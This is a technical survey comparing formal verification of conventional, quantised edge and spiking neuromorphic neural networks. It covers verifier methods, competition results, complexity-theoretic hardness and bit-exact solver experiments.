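# Verifying the safety of neuromorphic and edge AI systems compared with conventional neural networks

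## What verification means for a network, its arithmetic and its chip

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks its outputs only on examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network meets a stated condition across the whole set, which is usually infinite or far too large to test input by input. Researchers built the field around conventional networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, normally using 32-bit floating-point numbers on an ordinary processor or graphics card.

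Many networks now run on edge devices or neuromorphic chips. Edge devices are phones, vehicle computers, sensors and microcontrollers that run a network locally, often computing in small integers to save memory and energy. Neuromorphic chips run networks modelled more closely on nerve cells than conventional ones, with units that exchange one-bit pulses and keep a state over time. Engineers would like the same guarantees for these systems as for conventional networks, and whether they can have them depends a good deal on whether a proof covers the network, its arithmetic or its chip.

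### The verification problem

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, state the problem in one line. Take a network $f$, a condition $\varphi$ on its inputs and a condition $\psi$ on its outputs. The verifier must show that for every input $x$

$$\varphi(x) \wedge f(x) = y \Longrightarrow \psi(y).$$

The most common instance is local robustness, the property that no input within a set distance of a given input changes the network's decision. For an image classifier, $\varphi$ holds for every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, and $\psi$ holds if the original class still gets the highest score. With $\epsilon = 1/255$, each pixel value may move up or down by one level on the usual 256-level scale. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so even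 if they move only in whole levels, there are $3^{3072}$ pictures to cover, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A local robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one picture.

Controllers call for rules about the range of the output. One example comes from LinearizeNN, a benchmark described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The network steadies an aircraft as it taxis. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two further variables that stand for changes in the surroundings. The designers approximated the controller by a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space, and the verifier must show that the network stays within a band around the formula throughout that region:

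$$Ax + b + U_{lb} \le y \le Ax + b + U_{ub}.$$

Even a successful proof does not show that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway. Showing that requires verifying the controller together with a model of the aircraft's motion, which some tools also attempt.

A verifier is sound if every "proved" verdict it gives is true, and complete if it proves every condition that holds. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and always answering "proved" is complete but worse because some of the proofs may be false. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, shows why soundness needs an argument and not just a good search. It samples the network's outputs, pushes the samples towards the extremes by optimisation, and answers "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its author describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound,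 since the true range may be wider. The organisers penalised it for two answers on a benchmark of 21 rules about image-generating networks.

Claims of completeness nearly always include the condition "given enough time". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claim completeness on this condition for one common type of network. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit can also return "unknown".

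### How verifiers work

Most verification uses one of four families of methods, and a toy network shows how they differ. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$. The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the standard non-linear element of conventional networks. The output is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the rule to prove is $y \le 1.5$.

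An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings can be satisfied. The verifier gives it the network's equations together with the negation of the rule, here $y > 1.5$. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the rule holds. The formula gives each ReLU two cases: its input is non-negative and passes through unchanged, or its input is negative and the output is zero. The solver picks a case for each unit and checks whether the resulting linear inequalities can all be true. If they contradict each other, it records the choices responsible so that it never tries that combination again. In the toy example, $x \ge 0$ gives $y = x \le 1$, which contradicts $y > 1.5$. Negative $x$ also leads to a contradiction, so the rule holds. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses this method. Other solvers apply it to bit strings, which matters for integer networks.

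Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation under linear constraints with some variables restricted to integers. The trick is to give each ReLU a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $z$ must lie between known limits $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, four inequalities describe its output $h$ exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver then looks for the largest possible $y$. In the toy example this is 1, which is below 1.5, so the rule holds. Solvers handle such problems by first letting $a$ take fractional values, then forcing it to be 0 or 1. This works poorly when $l$ and $u$ are loose, so it is important to find tight limits beforehand.

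Bound propagation computes such limits for every neuron, layer by layer. The crudest version uses intervals. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, $y$ must lie between 0 and 2. This fails to prove the rule because it ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x$ and cannot both be 1. A better version bounds each unit by a linear function of the input. Over the range from −1 to 1, $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$, so the $x$ terms cancel in the sum and $y \le 1$. These calculations run very fast on graphics cards, but every ReLU whose input may have either sign adds some slack. In a deep network, the slack can accumulate until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

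Branch-and-bound recovers the precision by splitting the problem in two where the bounds are too loose. The verifier either cuts the input range or fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, then computes bounds again for each half. It keeps splitting any half where the bounds don't yet prove the rule. For the toy rule, intervals alone are enough after one cut at zero, because on each side one hidden unit is zero and the other is at most 1. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear and exact bounds are easy to compute, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But with $n$ undecided units there may be $2^n$ cases.

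How much splitting helps varies widely between benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then uses bound propagation without any splitting. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, it proved 54 rules, while the best tools proved 139. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 and the winner proved 121. The strongest verifiers combine these methods. Ladner and colleagues credit the top results to bound propagation on graphics cards inside a branch-and-bound search, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adds MILP for smaller networks.

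### One set of weights, several functions

The formula at the start of this section is ambiguous. A trained network is a list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them, and the function it computes depends on the arithmetic used. Henzinger and colleagues call each choice of arithmetic an interpretation of the network and distinguish three: exact real numbers, 32-bit floating point, and $k$-bit fixed-point integers.

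Processors can only approximate most real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the processor rounds after each operation, so 100,000,000 plus 1 comes out as 100,000,000. In most networks, these errors usually make no difference. Fixed-point arithmetic is integer arithmetic in which a set number of bits represents the fraction. When numbers have only four or eight bits in total, the differences from exact arithmetic are no longer small.

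Quantisation converts a floating-point network into an integer one. The engineer chooses a scale $s$, divides each number by it, rounds the result to an integer, and clamps anything outside the available range to the nearest limit. With 8-bit signed integers, which run from −128 to 127, and a scale of 0.02, the number 3.1 becomes 155, which is clamped to 127 and so represents 2.54. A weight of 0.37 becomes 18.5 before rounding, and whether the device stores 18 or 19 depends on how it rounds halves, which descriptions of a network often leave out.

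A quantised network is one whose weights, and often its activations (the values that pass between layers), are stored as integers of few bits. Its layers repeat the rounding and clamping each time they run. In the version that Henzinger and colleagues analyse, unit $i$ computes

$$x_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i, \qquad x_i'' = \lfloor x_i' \cdot 2^{-k_i} \rfloor, \qquad y_i = \max\{0, \min\{2^{N_i}-1,\; x_i''\}\}.$$

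The function adds up integer products and a constant $b_i$, drops the last $k_i$ bits, and clamps the result between zero and a ceiling set by $N_i$. If $k_i = 3$, every sum from 32 to 39 gives the same output, 4. A ReLU has one bend, but this function rises in steps, so the linear bounds that work well for real-valued networks fit it poorly.

A verdict therefore needs to state which arithmetic it applies to. Robustness in real arithmetic does not imply robustness in floating point, and neither implies robustness after quantisation. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them, with Mirco Giacobbe, built a network that satisfies or violates the same rule depending on the precision, and then observed such discrepancies in networks found in practice. They write that, ideally, a network would be verified under the exact arithmetic of the end device. Because methods for floating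 point were extremely slow, most researchers have instead verified the real-valued network and assumed that the two are close enough. Here, a verifier is called practically sound if it is sound about the outputs of the network as it runs on the device, which soundness in the ordinary sense does not guarantee.

### Spiking neurons and the chips that run them

A spiking network departs further from the conventional picture. Its neurons accumulate input over time and send a one-bit pulse, a spike, when they cross a threshold. The accumulated value that a neuron keeps from one time step to the next is its membrane potential, a term borrowed from biology. The most widely used model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so called because the potential drains away between inputs. Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, give the update in a general form.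 In the simplest discrete version, with potential $u_t$, leak factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, input spikes $x_{i,t}$ and threshold $\theta$, it reads

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i x_{i,t}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

After a spike ($s_t = 1$) the potential returns to a resting value, usually zero.

A neuron with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a single input of weight 0.6 fires after three input spikes in a row, because its potential rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. If the same three spikes arrive at every other step, the potential peaks at 0.6, 0.75 and about 0.79, and the neuron does not fire. Because the outcome depends on the timing of the spikes as well as their number, a rule for a spiking network has to cover a period of time, and the verifier has to track every neuron's potential throughout it.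 The neuron's output also jumps at the threshold, where a potential of 0.999 gives no spike and 1.000 gives one, so there is little tolerance for rounding near that point.

Ordinary data must first be converted into spikes. In rate coding, a stronger input produces more spikes, so a pixel at 80% brightness might fire in about 80 of 100 time steps, at regular intervals or at random. In latency coding, each input fires once, and a stronger input fires earlier. The choice affects what "a small change to the input" means. Darkening a pixel slightly under latency coding moves one spike to a later step. Under random rate coding, the same picture produces different spikes each time it is presented, so anyone proving robustness has to specify whether the change is measured in the picture or in the spikes, and which random draws the guarantee should cover.

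Edge accelerators are one of several kinds of hardware. They are processors, or parts of processors, that multiply and add small integers in bulk. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, runs 8-bit quantised networks. The networks that run on edge accelerators have conventional layers and differ from conventional networks only in their number format.

Neuromorphic chips go back to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who coined the word and built analogue circuits imitating neurons in the 1980s. Some of the best-known later designs, including Intel's Loihi, IBM's TrueNorth and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, are fully digital. They store a neuron's membrane potential as a number in memory, and in principle one can write down every bit of what the chip computes. Mixed-signal chips, such as Heidelberg's BrainScaleS and Zurich's DYNAPs family, hold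 the potential as a physical quantity in an analogue circuit and use digital signals only for the spikes. Gebregiorgis and colleagues explain that designers accept noisy analogue neurons in return for very low power, and that a neuromorphic algorithm does not necessarily need a fully deterministic platform to work well. That may be true of average accuracy, but noise makes it harder to prove that a property holds for every input.

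### What verifiers can do for conventional networks

The best public comparison of verification tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance (one network with one rule). A correct answer, whether a proof or a valid counterexample, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108; its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, up from the eight teams and 16 main benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues counted in 2025.

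Verifying the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, has become much faster. When researchers first verified them, checking a single rule took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The winning tool also proved all 18 rules for a much larger network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those rules allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

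Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The benchmark for vision transformers, which process images using attention, uses two cut-down networks of about 70,000 parameters and lets each pixel value change by up to 1/255. The winner proved 123 of 200 instances. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, and nobody produced a counterexample. The lack of counterexamples is limited evidence that the proofs are correct, because the designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

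A verifier that is sound in theory can still have bugs. One benchmark contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods miss them, and even the winner received a penalty on it, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties across the track and nnenum 58, though these counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it.

One benchmark in the main track comes close to edge practice. Its traffic-sign classifiers have weights that are almost all +1 or −1, an extreme form of quantisation meant for low-power devices. No tool proved any of the 45 instances in the eight minutes allowed for each, but the winner found counterexamples for 36, so at most nine could have been proved. This is stronger evidence that these particular networks are fragile than that binary networks cannot be verified.

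Nearly everything in this baseline concerns real-valued networks. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic, while the reference software that re-runs each claimed counterexample uses floating point, so the two can disagree near a decision boundary. To address this, the 2026 rules fix the software version and the processor. A counterexample that violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise and concede that it does not define validity independently of the implementation. PyRAT is a partial exception among the entrants, since its developers claim soundness under floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

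Nobody has formally verified a large language model in general use, though developers and outside evaluators test them, sometimes very thoroughly. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain why existing approaches rely mainly on empirical probing and testing. The number of texts up to $n$ tokens long grows exponentially with $n$, and to show that a rule holds for all of them, a sound verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try every one. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating the model with a simpler machine that existing tools can analyse, and they work this out for a transformer with a single layer.

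A verifier that looks inside the model can avoid enumeration by bounding small numerical changes, as it would for images. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, checking whether the predicted next token stays the same under a perturbation of radius 0.002. The method certified 54% of the samples when it widened its estimated error by a factor of 1.5. Some of those certificates were false, so the factor was raised to 2, which lowered the rate to 40%. No false certificate then appeared in 150 checks. Because the factor was chosen by sampling until no errors appeared, this is still a form of testing, though a sophisticated one. The language benchmark in VNN-COMP is much more modest. A language model turns sentences into vectors, and the tools verify only a small classifier with 128 hidden units that takes those vectors as input.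 The winner settled all 1,080 instances, 662 of them by finding a counterexample.

### Three steps at which a proof can be lost

Even if a verifier has correctly proved that a real-valued network obeys a rule, the rule can still fail at any of the three steps between that network and a working device.

Machine arithmetic rounds the real numbers used in a network's mathematical description. In 32-bit floating point, the change is usually tiny and matters only for inputs close to a decision boundary. In 4-bit or 8-bit integers, it can be large. In a spiking network, a rounding error in one membrane potential can add or remove a spike, which then affects everything downstream. A verifier can account for rounding exactly by using a bit-exact model, which reproduces every bit of the hardware's result. Theory and solver experiments are needed to determine whether this is computationally practical.

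Compiling a network can also change its results. The equation for a layer may sum a thousand products without specifying the order of addition. Compilers and libraries choose the order, merge operations, and replace algorithms with mathematically equivalent ones. In floating point, each of these choices can alter the last digits. Integer sums come out the same in any order as long as no intermediate result overflows, which is an advantage of quantised networks that discussions of their coarse rounding tend to miss. Two programs running the same quantised network can still give different results if they round or clamp at different points. A proof about the deployed network therefore has to refer to the deployment environment, meaning the hardware, number format, libraries and order of operations used to run it.

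The last step is from the program to the physical chip. A digital chip, neuromorphic or not, reproduces the program's bits unless a fault occurs, such as a particle strike flipping a bit in memory. Proofs can allow for such faults if the errors they assume are stated precisely. A mixed-signal chip deviates even in normal operation. Two analogue neurons of the same design behave slightly differently, and a single neuron may vary slightly from one run to the next. No bit-exact model can reproduce what happens inside the neuron, so a proof has to cover a range of possible behaviour, and the width of that range has to come from measurements of the chip.

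## Whether theory says quantised and spiking networks are harder to verify

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with their size, can partly answer whether a bit-exact model of a quantised or spiking network must be harder to verify than a real-valued network. In 2020 Henzinger and colleagues proved that quantised networks can be harder to verify than real-valued ones, and gave this as part of the reason why tools for quantised networks lag behind. The theorem is correct, but its hard cases need numbers of exponential length. The difference in complexity class disappears at the word lengths real devices use.

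### Real-valued networks and NP-completeness

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a formula true, where the clauses are of the form "a or b or not c". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings to try, but checking any one of them is quick. 3SAT belongs to the class NP, which consists of problems where every yes answer has a certificate (here, a setting that works) that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A method that solved 3SAT quickly in every case would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, but nobody knows of such a method.

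For networks, the yes-or-no question is whether some allowed input breaks the rule. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, stated in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks with linear conditions, meaning inequalities between weighted sums. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired part of the proof and gave a different argument for membership in NP. They used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, one bit per unit, as the certificate instead of the violating input. As in branch-and-bound, fixing the pattern leaves a linear network, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any allowed input fits the pattern and breaks the rule.

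The proof of hardness builds a network out of a 3SAT formula. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, set out the pieces. For inputs that are 0 or 1, with $s = x + y + z$,

$$\text{not } x = \mathrm{relu}(1-x), \qquad x \text{ or } y \text{ or } z = \mathrm{relu}(s) - \mathrm{relu}(s-1),$$

$$c_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } c_n = \mathrm{relu}(c_1 + \dots + c_n - (n-1)).$$

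Another part of the network rejects inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can output 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3SAT quickly. Restricting the network's shape doesn't make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with just one layer, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved it in *Iterated Narrow Networks* for deep networks with at most four neurons in each layer.

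Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and there is no known certificate for a correct "proved" verdict that is always short. Competition organisers can therefore check a claimed counterexample quickly by re-running it, but they have no similarly quick test for a claimed proof.

### The PSPACE-hardness theorem

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because the computer can try certificates one after another and reuse the memory. Most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger. Its standard hard problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, for example "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$, either $x$ and $y$ differ or $z$ is 1". This resembles a game in which an opponent chooses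 $x$ and $z$ and the player chooses $y$. A winning strategy is a table of replies, which can have up to $2^k$ entries when there are $k$ "for every" variables.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, if the condition on the outputs can be a bit-vector formula. Such a formula applies "and", "or" and "not" to whole words, bit by bit, and tests words for equality. The proof translates a quantified formula with $k$ "for all" variables into a network whose numbers are $2^k$ bits long. Each bit position stands for one combination of values of those variables, so the network processes all the combinations at once.

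In the example, $k = 2$ and each word has four bits, one for each value of $(x, z)$ in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1). The network produces the constant words 0101 for $x$ and 0011 for $z$. The word for $y$ comes from an input whose first two bits give the replies to $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Because $y$ must not depend on $z$, the network copies these two bits across the word, so the replies 1 and 0 become 1010. The output condition then evaluates the formula on whole words. The words 0101 and 1010 differ in every position, so the result is 1111, which means that the player wins against every choice. An input that gives all ones exists exactly when the quantified formula is true.

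To copy the block, the network shifts the word by the block's length and adds the result to the original, which doubles the number of copies. It then repeats this with a longer shift. Each variable needs at most $2k + 4$ neurons, so the network stays small even though its words become very long.

### Word lengths on real devices

Twenty "for every" variables require words of 1,048,576 bits. Complexity theory measures a problem by the length of its description, which states that word length in only seven digits. *Efficiently Solving Bit-Vector Problems Using Model Checkers*, by Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, reports a 225-byte formula about million-bit words that grew to 129 megabytes when a solver expanded it into logic gates.

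Quantised networks typically store numbers in 4 to 8 bits and add them up in 32-bit registers. If the size of the problem includes every bit of a word, as a device must store it, an input that causes a violation is itself a short certificate of that violation. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard remarked in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) that the search for a violation would then presumably be in NP. Alsmann and colleagues proved this a year later for both linear and bit-vector conditions.

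The argument that the problem is in NP is to guess an input, run the network on it in the device's own arithmetic, and check the result. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, the guessed input, which serves as the certificate, has 6,272 bits. If the network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and ten outputs, the check takes 52,544 multiplications. This assumes a known order of operations; covering every possible order is a separate difficulty. The problem is still NP-hard because the 3SAT construction uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable fixed-point format represents exactly. The search for a violation is therefore NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks.

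The two groups disagree about where the extra hardness in the 2020 theorem comes from. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantised network, because deciding whether their kind of bit-vector formula can be satisfied is in NP on its own. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the condition language. Their results suggest that neither explanation is complete, since the richer language does not change the complexity class at ordinary word lengths, and the theorem's proof also needs exponentially long words. The complexity of bit-vector logic depends on how word length is counted even without a network. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2012) note in *Complexity of Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* that the logic with the usual operations is NP-complete when the problem's size counts every bit. When the description gives only the width as a number, the logic is complete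 for NEXPTIME, a class whose certificates can be exponentially long.

The conditions used in practice are also simpler than those the theorem needs. Henzinger and colleagues point out that most are combinations of linear inequalities, while their language can express much more. Alsmann and colleagues state that with linear conditions the problem stays NP-complete even for exponentially long words. Their proof of this is less convincing than the one for ordinary words, because it relies on a bound on the size of solutions from exact linear programming without working out how rounding affects that bound. No conclusion about real devices depends on this proof.

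Alsmann and colleagues also proved that the problem is in PSPACE for bit-vector conditions and very long fixed-point words. Their procedure reads the words one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, and stores little more than the carries. This method is hard to apply to general floating-point numbers because adding two of them requires first aligning their digits, which may be very far apart. The exact complexity class for general floating-point numbers is still open.

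### Spiking networks with a time limit

There seems to be no published complexity theorem for verifying the leaky integrate-and-fire networks that neuromorphic chips run, but the main cases can be derived from published results in a few extra steps.

If the network runs for $T$ steps and then stops, as a spiking image classifier normally does, it can be converted into an ordinary circuit without loops. Each neuron is replaced with $T$ copies, one per step, and each copy receives the membrane potential of the one before it, so the circuit is about $T$ times as large as the network. Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, proved that a conventional computer can simulate such a network in polynomial time, provided that its size and number of steps are polynomial. They were comparing neuromorphic and conventional computers, not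 studying verification, but their result implies that the search for a violation is in NP, because a guessed set of input spikes can be checked by simulating the network.

Verifying a spiking network with a time limit is NP-hard, because the network can encode 3SAT in a few time steps. With a leak factor of 0, a neuron with two inputs of weight 1 computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. "Not" can be computed with a negative weight and a neuron that always fires. Verification with a time limit is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying conventional networks.

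The argument also extends to real-valued inputs that stay constant during the run. Nguyen, Araya and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Spike?*, showed that discrete-time networks of this type divide the input space into regions with flat sides and give a constant output on each. A verifier can therefore guess which neurons spike at which steps and use a linear program to check whether any allowed input produces that pattern, much as Sälzer and Lange did for ReLUs. However, the guess needs 100,000 bits for 1,000 neurons and 100 steps, compared with 1,000 bits for a ReLU network with 1,000 units.

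### Spiking networks that keep running

A controller or an always-on sensor may run for months without a reset. If a chip has $N$ neurons and stores each potential in $b$ bits, the potentials alone can take $2^{bN}$ combinations, while a description of the network stays short. For 100 neurons with 8-bit potentials, that is about $10^{240}$ states. This growth limits tools that list the states explicitly, even on small networks. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) presents CogSpike, which turns a network with random firing into a Markov chain and analyses the chain exhaustively. Ten neurons with 16 levels of potential each could produce a trillion states.

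A search for a bad state can guess each input and update the state without listing every state. It stores only the current state and a step counter, so the problem is in PSPACE. The matching lower bound comes from neuroscience. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) studied networks of threshold neurons with loops and no stored potential. They proved that deciding whether an output neuron ever fires from one fixed starting state is PSPACE-complete, even when the weights come from a small fixed set and each neuron has at most six connections. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a leak factor of 0 behaves like one of these neurons, so the hardness result also applies to networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

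Their question concerns a single run, not a range of inputs. That run is hard to predict because it can be so long. A 60-bit counter that advances 1,000 times a second takes about 37 million years to return to its starting value.

A fair comparison here is with conventional networks that also have loops. Bournez and colleagues studied ReLU networks that use exact arithmetic and feed their output back in as input. The entries for spiking networks below come from the arguments above, with the PSPACE-hardness result taken from Sharma and Srivastava.

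| Time limit | ReLU network with feedback, exact arithmetic | Spiking network, fixed-width potentials |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ steps, each counted towards the problem's size | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| $T$ steps, with $T$ written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer correctly in every case. The problem is undecidable because an exact real number has unlimited digits, so one neuron can store the whole memory of a general-purpose computer. Bournez and colleagues encode that memory in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. Fixed-width numbers make this impossible, so in this respect low precision makes verification easier. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) similarly considers limiting input length or using fixed-width arithmetic to make satisfiability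 decidable for another architecture that keeps a state over time.

Verification can be hard even when a network uses only small numbers. Sälzer and colleagues studied quantised graph networks, which might label accounts in a social network as human or bot. A rule about such a network has to hold for every possible graph of accounts. Verification is PSPACE-complete even with 3-bit numbers, but finding a violation is in NP if the number of layers and the number of neighbours per node are limited. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each node also receives a sum over the whole graph. Finding a violation is then NEXPTIME-complete, and so provably outside NP, unless the size of the graph is limited. Without these limits, a counterexample can be exponentially larger than the network, which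 takes the problem out of NP.

### Worst cases and deployed networks

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. NP-completeness does not support so strong a conclusion. A computer can translate either verification problem into the other in polynomial time, but the translation may enlarge the problem or destroy structure that solvers rely on. For the picture classifier above, which has 96 hidden units, splitting into cases gives at most $2^{96}$ patterns in the real-valued version, but up to $64^{96} = 2^{576}$ in a 6-bit version, where each unit can have 64 output levels. A bit-level solver need not work through these cases, but the problem's membership in NP does not show how well such a solver will perform.

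The hardness proofs are an equally limited guide to practice, because their difficult instances are logic puzzles encoded as networks, which nobody deploys. A trained spiking controller might have a range for each neuron's potential such that, if all the potentials start within their ranges, they are still within them after one step. If no state within those ranges violates the safety rule, checking that one step proves the controller safe for as long as it runs. PSPACE-hardness suggests that some networks have no such short proof, but not that a given trained network lacks one.

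Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, while a deployed network has a fixed size. The aircraft-taxiing controller described earlier has four inputs. If a device read each as an 8-bit number, there would be about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a million per second would check them all in 72 minutes, so quantisation would have made verification trivial. The 28-by-28 picture has $2^{6272}$ possible inputs, which is too many to check one by one, and only experiments can show how well solvers perform.

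## Solver experiments on quantised networks

A proof that a real-valued network is robust does not cover its quantised version, because quantisation slightly shifts every intermediate value, which can change a decision. For example, a device that outputs "yes" for any value above 0.3 would, in exact arithmetic, output "yes" for 5/16 (0.3125). With one fractional bit, the device can store only multiples of 1/2, so it rounds 5/16 to 1/2 and still outputs "yes". With two fractional bits, it rounds 5/16 to 1/4 and outputs "no". With three, 5/16 lies exactly halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, so if the device rounds halves up, it stores 3/8 and outputs "yes" again.

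The rounding example comes from *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020), which also presents a small network with one input, four hidden units and two outputs. One fractional bit is enough to store all its weights exactly, so only rounding between layers can introduce errors. For inputs within 1 of 3/2, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable to attack with two. For inputs within 2 of 9/2, it is robust with two but vulnerable with one or three. Verifying a network at one precision therefore does not establish that it is robust at a higher or lower one.

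The number of bits is not enough to identify the function either. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, describe a network that computes

$$\max(0,\,2x_1-3x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1+4x_2)$$

and must never output less than 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498 the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits it falls to about 2.69, which breaks the rule. Truncating the inputs is enough to explain the drop. Rounding them to the nearest available values would give 0.75 and 0.5, and the output would be 2.75.

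### Networks as formulas over bit strings

Giacobbe and colleagues built the first complete verifier for networks with several bits per number. It encodes the network as a formula over bit strings, with each unit's sum, shift and clamp computed exactly as on the hardware. An SMT solver then searches for an input that violates the property being checked, as it would for a real-valued network.

The way the long sums were encoded affected solver speed most. In the classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues studied, each unit in the first hidden layer adds up 784 products. Hardware adds them to a running total one at a time, and a formula that copies this is a chain of 783 additions. The researchers instead split the sum in half, then split each half again, and so on, which gives a tree about ten additions deep. The result is the same because they made the bit strings long enough to rule out overflow.

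With the chain, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image on a 6-bit network and hit the 16-hour limit on every network above 6 bits. With the tree, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits and could handle networks of up to 10 bits. Three other solvers (Z3, CVC4 and Yices2) ran out of time or memory at 6 bits with either layout.

The classifier reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. It has 890 neurons and the same layout as the picture classifier in the discussion of complexity. For each of 300 test images, Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether an attacker could change the classifier's decision by shifting every pixel by at most one brightness level (two for the last 100 images). They ran the same checks with Reluplex, which verifies the real-valued version of the network. At least one method timed out on 56 images, which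 left 244 for comparison.

| Bits | Median time per image | Robust as a real-valued network, attackable when quantised | Attackable as a real-valued network, robust when quantised | Accuracy when quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
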